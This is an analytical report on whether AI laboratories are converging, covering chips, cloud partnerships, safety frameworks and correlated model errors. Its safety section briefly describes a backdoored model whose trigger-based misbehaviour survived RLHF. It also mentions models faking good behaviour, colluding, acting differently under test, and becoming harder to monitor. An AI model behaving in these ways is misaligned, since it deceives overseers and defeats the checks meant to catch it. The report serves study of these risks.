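AI chips favour some designs largely because they calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), each with n rows and n columns. Each of the n² entries in the result takes about n multiplications and n additions, so the job takes about 2n³ operations. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, and the chip must read two matrices and write a third, so it moves at least 6n² bytes:

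operations per byte = 2n³ / 6n² = n/3

If the chip instead multiplies a matrix by a vector (a single column of numbers), it does only 2n² operations. It still has to read the whole matrix, which takes up 2n² bytes, so it does about one operation per byte however large the matrix is.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, a GPU released in 2022, implies a top speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for ordinary matrices. The chip's memory can supply 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a calculation needs about 295 operations per byte to reach that speed. Multiplying two matrices with 900 or more rows and columns meets this threshold, but multiplying a matrix by one vector uses only about 0.3% of the chip's top speed. Published figures imply similar thresholds of about 280 for Nvidia's newer B200 and 230 for Amazon's Trainium2, so a laboratory that changed supplier would face much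 the same pressure to choose methods that rely on large matrix multiplications.

Training a transformer suits these chips well. The model processes every token of a training text at once, so most of the work is large matrix multiplications. Older recurrent networks had to process each text one word at a time, although developers could partly compensate by training on many texts at once. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and his colleagues presented faster training as one of the transformer's advantages.

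Chips are much harder to keep busy when a model writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time. A company can answer 300 users at once and apply each weight it fetches to all of them. For this part of the work, that raises the ratio of computation to data fetched to about 300. But the model also uses a key-value cache, which stores information about the earlier tokens in each conversation. Each user has a different cache, so serving more users doesn't raise the ratio for the work that uses the cache.

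Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to shrink the cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. At those rates, a 100,000-token conversation would need about 7 gigabytes in DeepSeek's model and 52 in Meta's. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

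Alternatives to the transformer face the same pressure. Mamba avoids the steep rise in computation that attention requires as texts get longer. In 2024 its inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, made it faster in Mamba-2 by reorganising its calculations so that more of them were matrix multiplications, which transformers also use and GPUs do quickly.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the industry may be neglecting text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it, because chips are optimised for transformers. If laboratories are neglecting the method, the chips are probably not the main reason. A diffusion model works on many tokens at once, so it should do more operations per byte than a model that writes one token at a time, and many text-diffusion models are themselves transformers.

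### A model designed around its chips

DeepSeek has described in unusual detail how its hardware influenced its V3 model. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with American export rules. H800s in the same server can exchange only 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for H100s.

This limit affected how V3 chooses its experts, the small sub-networks that process each token. The model sends each token to eight of 256 experts, which are spread over eight servers in the arrangement Zhao and colleagues describe. Even on the H800, links within a server are about four times as fast as links between servers. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, it would cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limits each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the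 faster links then carry it to the right chips.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as 16-bit ones. In tests on two smaller models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%. DeepSeek tried another 8-bit format, LogFMT, which spaces numbers on a logarithmic scale. On models with about 7 billion weights, training with LogFMT was more accurate than with the standard 8-bit formats. But Nvidia's chips converted numbers to and from LogFMT too slowly, which could add 50 to 100% overhead to communication, so DeepSeek abandoned the format.

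DeepSeek found that the LogFMT number format worked but rejected it because of the chip, so LogFMT is better evidence for the hardware lottery than capsule networks are. A number format is a small part of a model, though, and DeepSeek never tested LogFMT at full scale.

Some of these adaptations may last only until laboratories replace their chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network between servers would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, but a laboratory with the newer system would have much less reason to restrict its experts to four servers. Laboratories with the same chips have a reason to make the same compromises, but DeepSeek's slower links led it to make one that others didn't need.

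### Who depends on whom

Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, Amazon designs Trainium, and AMD has signed deals with several laboratories. But a laboratory that buys from all of them still depends on the same factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all the fast memory these chips need.

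Laboratories get much of their computing power through cloud companies, several of which have also invested in them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded internal documents from five companies about three such partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, also collected the publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Invested in the laboratory | Laboratory's promised spending on the partner's cloud |
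|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returns to the investor as payment for computing. One cloud company noted in an internal document that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it for its own work.

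These figures go up to January 2025, and suppliers have since formed more ties with rival laboratories. OpenAI, which had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019, announced in November 2025 that it would buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. That same month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Nvidia has also backed OpenAI. Laboratories now depend less on any one cloud company, but more of them use the same companies.

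Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the main website through which developers share open-weight models. It agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for the company, which has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Nvidia promised that nobody would need its chips to build on the site or release models through it, but it could still favour its own products, for example by making them the easiest option. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) identifies this kind of steering as the thing to watch.

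NDTV reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so any effect on which models developers build or use is still speculative.

### Shared outages and shortages

Two laboratories' systems can fail together even if their models have nothing in common. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. Someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once.

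Cloud companies have long outages too. Willison quotes Amazon's account of a 14.5-hour outage in October 2025. A delayed program replaced a current list of internet addresses with an old one, and another program then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left no addresses for a database service that many other services rely on. The outage shows that a large cloud region can fail, but the quoted passage does not mention any AI laboratory, so it is not evidence that the outage disrupted several of them at once.

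Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down within a few days of one another in early September 2026. The timing doesn't prove a common cause, because the companies could have had separate problems, or users who had lost one assistant could have overloaded the others.

The evidence of shortages is better, though the FTC's internal documents go only to September 2024. Some developers waited months for AI chips in 2023, and one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share. So large laboratories with long contracts were better protected, while newcomers that might have tried something different had more trouble getting chips. A shortage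 can therefore reduce variety even if it doesn't change what established laboratories do.

A long interruption at TSMC or the memory makers would be worse for laboratories that count on having several suppliers, because it could cut deliveries of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips at the same time. The laboratories have not yet faced such an interruption, so it is unclear how well they would cope.

### What suppliers gain besides money

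The FTC report contains the best public evidence of suppliers' influence over strategy, although redactions often hide which company it describes. At least one partnership required the laboratory to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. At least one cloud company also saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major laboratory did not train only on a competitor's chips.

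Some of the partnerships could spread methods from one company to another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models themselves, and the FTC found that the partnerships could give cloud companies access to a laboratory's model specifications and development methods. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs, a permitted form of distillation. In at least one partnership, employees could spend most of their time working inside the other company, and one respondent called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

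A partnership can also eliminate a separate attempt to build a model. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to "double-spend" by developing generative AI in-house while also funding a laboratory to do it.

Laboratories influence their suppliers in return. Anthropic helps Amazon design future versions of Trainium, and OpenAI tested Microsoft's designs for its Maia chip. Any other customer that later rents those chips will be using hardware that Amazon or Microsoft adapted to a competitor's models.

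The report mostly documents plans and contractual rights, with little about what changed as a result. It cautions that companies used their consultation rights to varying degrees, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. It does not identify a case in which a cloud company made a laboratory change its architecture or training method. There is fairly strong evidence of commercial influence, but little evidence that it makes models more alike.

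There is even less public evidence about Nvidia. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the Justice Department has explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Any such offers would have encouraged laboratories to build more of their systems from Nvidia parts. An investigation is not evidence that Nvidia made them, and the department may never bring a case.

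### Do different chips produce different methods?

Google trains Gemini on TPUs and OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia GPUs, yet both companies build transformers. This suggests that what the two kinds of chips have in common affects model design much more than the differences between them.

Anthropic is a closer comparison because it runs the same models on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company holds all three versions to "strict equivalence standards" so that customers get answers of the same quality whichever chip runs the model. A company with this policy has reason to avoid designs that run well on only one chip, so using several suppliers could make its methods more conventional.

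The chips did not always produce equivalent results. Anthropic traced a period of poor answers in August and September 2025 to three faults. One was a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This error was not specific to one type of chip, and it affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour.

The other two faults occurred on TPUs. One was a configuration mistake that caused some models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or to make obvious mistakes in code. The other was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the TPU. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. Under certain conditions, the bug made this method return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token. An earlier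 workaround had hidden the bug until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround.

Neither TPU fault affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Running a model in several places therefore gave some protection, but differences in chips don't fully explain this, since Google's cloud also uses TPUs and the configuration mistake was in Anthropic's own service. A compiler bug could in principle affect every laboratory that uses TPUs, including Google, although Anthropic reports only its effects on Claude.

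These faults arose while Anthropic was running finished models, so they aren't evidence of whether training on different chips would have led to a different design. Huawei's models offer more direct evidence. In 2025 Huawei reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Pangu has the same main features as DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia hardware. Both models send each token to eight of 256 experts, compress the attention cache in the same way, and learn to predict more than one token ahead.

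Huawei's hardware did affect the details. In a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, engineers divided the experts into equal groups and made every token use the same number of experts from each group, which spread the work evenly across chips. DeepSeek had instead limited the number of servers each token could be sent to. Both companies changed the rules for assigning tokens to experts but kept the mixture-of-experts transformer.

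Pangu is weak evidence that two teams would arrive at this design separately, because DeepSeek had published V3 several months earlier and Huawei could have copied it. It is also a limited test of whether different hardware leads to different designs. Ascend chips, like GPUs and TPUs, have special circuits for multiplying matrices, so many of the same design choices work well on them. No laboratory has publicly trained a frontier model on a chip without such circuits.

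## Are the laboratories' safety methods converging too?

A laboratory loses little if a rival copies its safety methods, but much more if the rival copies its methods for building a stronger model. Laboratories therefore publish a good deal about their safety methods, and other laboratories have adopted many of them.

### Training models to behave

Almost every laboratory uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly introduced its modern form in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices. This uses Arena's formula for ranking models, with e^r as an answer's strength, so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then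 trains the main model to write answers with high scores. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that RLHF also makes a model more useful and is only moderately expensive, so competition could explain its spread even if laboratories had no concern for safety.

Anthropic introduced a cheaper source of feedback in December 2022. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges which answer is better using written principles that Anthropic calls a constitution. Google researchers showed in 2023 that this works even when the judge and the model in training start from the same weights, though the judge may well then have the same blind spots as the model it grades.

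Laboratories have also begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023, and OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as an echo of Anthropic's approach. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He thinks OpenAI still relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character, and that the contrast may have widened because OpenAI cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, so these documents are better evidence of what the two companies want than of how their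 models behave.

In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a way to train reasoning models to think about safety rules explicitly. A model is first given the rules and writes out reasoning that applies them to a request. OpenAI keeps the best examples, removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the edited examples, so that it learns to recall the relevant rule without being shown it. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning with a judge model that is given the rules. Few laboratories publish their full post-training recipes, so it is unclear how many others do something similar.

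### The spread of safety frameworks

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of written plans for managing severe risks in 2023. Anthropic published the first such plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards.

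OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. METR reports that four more have since joined. Companies with a framework generally commit to testing for severe risks, protecting model weights from theft, adding safeguards before release and creating some form of accountability.

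The frameworks differ in which dangers they cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capability and began rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's February 2026 policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but it no longer mentions cyber operations, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

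Companies' safety work may also differ more than their frameworks do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

### Safety that depends on competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their safety commitments depend on what other companies do. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Six months later OpenAI gave itself a similar option, provided that overall risk did not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI may have copied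 the exception, or both companies may have responded to the same competition.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development or deployment if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports, but turned some of its more demanding future measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

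The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

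These rules can spread weak safety practices as well as strong ones. If OpenAI adopts a cheap, effective safeguard, Anthropic would be expected to adopt it too. But Anthropic's promise to match the others no longer applies if even one close competitor lacks strong safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still prefer the new policy, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old one.

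Both companies have since slowed down. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

### Law, imitation and professional norms

DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures (coercion, imitation and professional norms) all seem to affect the laboratories' safety methods, although their effects are hard to separate. The clearest coercive pressure is law. CSIS compared several laws and codes, including the EU's code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The EU code is voluntary, but it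 explains how companies can meet duties under the EU's AI Act.

The four differ more in scope and detail. The Californian and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, and its code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Illinois requires outside evaluation. The EU code does too but allows exceptions, and legislators in California and New York dropped the requirement.

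Companies had adopted many of these practices before the laws required them. CSIS found that bills resembling existing industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. For instance, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS explains the similarity as "coevolution", in which the same companies and experts advised several governments at once. One of these experts was Rishi Bommasani, who had earlier studied whether systems with shared components fail the same people. He helped lead a working group on the EU code and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after the veto.

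Legislators therefore mostly wrote down what the leading laboratories already did, although they can now compel latecomers to do the same. Law may also have standardised companies' documents more than their safety practices. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU code. Anthropic has a similar compliance document, and both companies keep their own safety frameworks alongside these documents.

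Imitation is easiest to see with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory and assess its safety practices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. METR did not publish the results of its review inside Anthropic until November, so OpenAI made its promise before the practice had a proven record at Anthropic.

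Hiring may encourage imitation too. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could lead rivals to overestimate the practice's importance.

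Professional norms also spread through a small group of people. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 RLHF paper, later founded the research centre that METR grew out of. His co-authors included Amodei and Jan Leike, who has since worked on alignment at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 laboratory employees issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and two months later Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The similar titles suggest that staff and executives were discussing the same idea, but don't show that the letter changed any company's policy. Employees have some influence, since researchers who feel ignored can move to a competitor.

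### Do safety techniques fail together?

Defence-in-depth protects much less if the safety techniques it combines fail together. In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

Dung and Mai compared RLHF and RLAIF with five other techniques:

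- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which can end up performing better than its supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result.
- In representation engineering, developers find and alter the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
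- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

They then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. Their summary table gives these results:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
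| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour elsewhere | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Lessons from safety training generalise dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

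RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this largely to the common training process, in which a model gains most of its abilities before safety training begins. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost too much for most companies in a close race. Debate and representation engineering look like a promising pair because they share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation.

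Laboratories will accept some added expense for safety, though. According to The Next Web, OpenAI now requires monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute used in its most capable training runs. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to lose a good deal of capability as well, and a company may be less willing to accept that than a larger bill.

A 2024 experiment that Dung and Mai cite gives some evidence that safety techniques can fail together. Researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in its prompt. Training on good answers, RLHF and training on deliberately difficult prompts did not remove the behaviour, even in combination. Because the researchers planted this fault, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by themselves.

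The comparison is conceptual. Dung and Mai did not measure how often any technique fails, so nobody can calculate a correlation from their table. They also chose conditions general enough to affect many kinds of technique, which made overlap likely. They left out monitoring and safety testing, two of the safeguards that laboratories use most. Their table is also inconsistent with their discussion in places. For example, it lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the discussion that it may be prone to both.

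The analysis compares techniques rather than laboratories, but it is relevant to whether one laboratory's model can back up another's. If both laboratories rely on RLHF, people may be unable to judge either model's answers when the questions are hard enough. The two models could still make different mistakes, because the laboratories use different raters, data and written principles.

### Common floors and common assumptions

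Much of this sameness is intentional. Governments and companies set minimum standards, such as those on security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, to remove harmful differences between laboratories, such as one leaving its model weights poorly protected. Each laboratory can choose how to meet these standards and can exceed them. However, CSIS warns that the most widely accepted measures are only the least that everyone involved could agree on.

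Capability thresholds also set a minimum standard, but they work only if developers can tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic (2026) found this harder than expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that stronger models are available before the studies finish. If models also learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them, many companies' thresholds could fail at once, especially if the companies share a tester.

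The Californian and New York laws also share the assumption that the most dangerous models will come from large companies using a great deal of compute. A dangerous small model could fall outside both. California's governor gave this risk as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold. The EU's different rules provide some backup, because its AI Office can designate smaller models as risky.

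On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss per token. The loss is calculated as in distillation, but on ordinary text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and better prediction lowers it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

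However, perplexity could miss some kinds of progress, because post-training and extra compute at the time of use can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If every laboratory relied on perplexity, all of them could overlook the same advance. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations alongside it, which would reduce this risk if those evaluations detect progress that perplexity misses.

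OpenAI also wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Yet OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If monitoring stopped working above some level of capability, laboratories that relied on it could all lose their main safeguard at about the same time.

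Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing safeguards that fail in different conditions, even if they are individually less reliable. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions. Adding a second monitor that misses exactly the same actions leaves the miss rate at 1%, whereas adding a safeguard that misses 20% of dangerous actions, independently of the monitor, cuts it to 0.2%.

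## How alike are the models of different laboratories?

Shared staff, suppliers and methods can lead laboratories to build similar models. To measure this similarity, researchers have compared models' answers to exam questions, their forecasts and their writing. Most comparisons found a good deal of agreement, including on wrong answers. Researchers dispute how often unrelated models would agree when given the same questions.

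### Agreeing on the wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had already recorded. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard supplied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. These models came from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. A Hugging Face leaderboard supplied the answers of 349 open-weight models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

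Two accurate models agree on many questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often a pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, random picking would produce 12.7% agreement, but the average was 42.3%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

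Identical mistakes are worse for a customer than different ones because comparing two systems' answers doesn't reveal them. A hospital that compares two translations of a leaflet, for example, will miss a mistranslation that appears in both. On HELM, when at least one of two average models from different companies was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. They disagreed in the other 76% of cases, so a comparison would have exposed the problem.

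Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, made almost identical mistakes on HELM. They were both wrong on about 22% of its questions, some 3,100 in all, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, or all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related. Agreement this close is hard to explain without some link, such as a common base model, but the link can't be identified from the answers alone.

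Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then used the ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, 20 firms with the same vacancy each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants by lottery, about 0.3% would have got none (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got none. The models were therefore far from interchangeable. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm may also have been unsuitable for the job.

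### Same company or same accuracy?

If each laboratory's own choices largely determined its models' mistakes, two models from one company should share many more errors than two models from rivals. Kim and colleagues estimated how much several characteristics of a pair added to its rate of agreement when both models were wrong, holding the other characteristics constant:

| Characteristic of the pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
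|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | Not available | +7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

The accuracy row adds the separate effects of each model's accuracy to the extra effect when both are accurate. A model one standard deviation above average is more accurate than about five in six of the others.

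On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as company in determining how often models shared mistakes. After allowing for accuracy, models from rival companies were nearly as likely to share mistakes as models from the same company. In the résumé test, the effect of coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from zero. On Hugging Face, company and architecture mattered more than a standard deviation of accuracy, probably because that leaderboard includes many models fine-tuned from other people's models. HELM is the better guide to frontier laboratories because it concentrates on larger companies' models.

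The link with accuracy suggests that models make more similar mistakes as they improve, which would make a second model's opinion less useful. Among cases where at least one of two HELM models was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer rises from 24% to about 32% when both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy.

However, errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern. Suppose the key is wrong for three questions, and good models give the true answer to all three. The test marks those answers wrong, so the models appear to share three mistakes. If two weak models both fail on 30 questions, these three make up a tenth of their shared failures. If two strong models both fail on only six, the same three make up half. The strong pair would then seem to agree more on its errors even if its real errors were no more alike. Faulty questions are common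 enough in other benchmarks to make this a serious possibility, but Kim and colleagues did not test for it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, called CAPA. It counts all agreement, on right answers as well as wrong ones, and subtracts the amount that the models' accuracy would lead one to expect:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

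A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means the models always agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a four-option test correctly. If their errors are independent and random, both are right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their score is 0.28. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Kim and colleagues report that this study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

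The "oversight" in the title means using one model to judge another's work. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers on HELM as the answer key. Each judge inflated the scores of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also gave better models lower scores than they deserved, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Several judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

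Both studies used models that laboratories have since replaced. Goel and colleagues' models included Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, and the most recent models in the résumé test included GPT-4o mini and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. If the link between accuracy and shared errors still holds, today's models should agree on even more of their mistakes. That is an extrapolation, because today's leading models are more accurate than almost any model in either study.

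### Metaphors and forecasts

Multiple-choice exams can't show whether models write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended prompts and compared the meanings of the answers. They used a program that converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They found that each model tended to repeat itself and that different models' answers were also much alike. In their best-known example, they reported that answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two groups.

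Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the time metaphors with several methods and did not find two groups. They also object that Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will be closer in meaning than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so at least part of the sameness isn't fixed in training.

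People's answers to the same prompt are a better comparison. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. The size of this difference depends on which people take part, since students from one school may also write similar metaphors.

Forecasts also test how alike models are, because models can be confidently wrong about the future in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities of "yes" that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

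Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three had been extremely confident and right. Without these, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. He concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". He estimates that averaging them is equivalent to having about 1.3 independent forecasters, while the usual formula for averages gives about 1.2.

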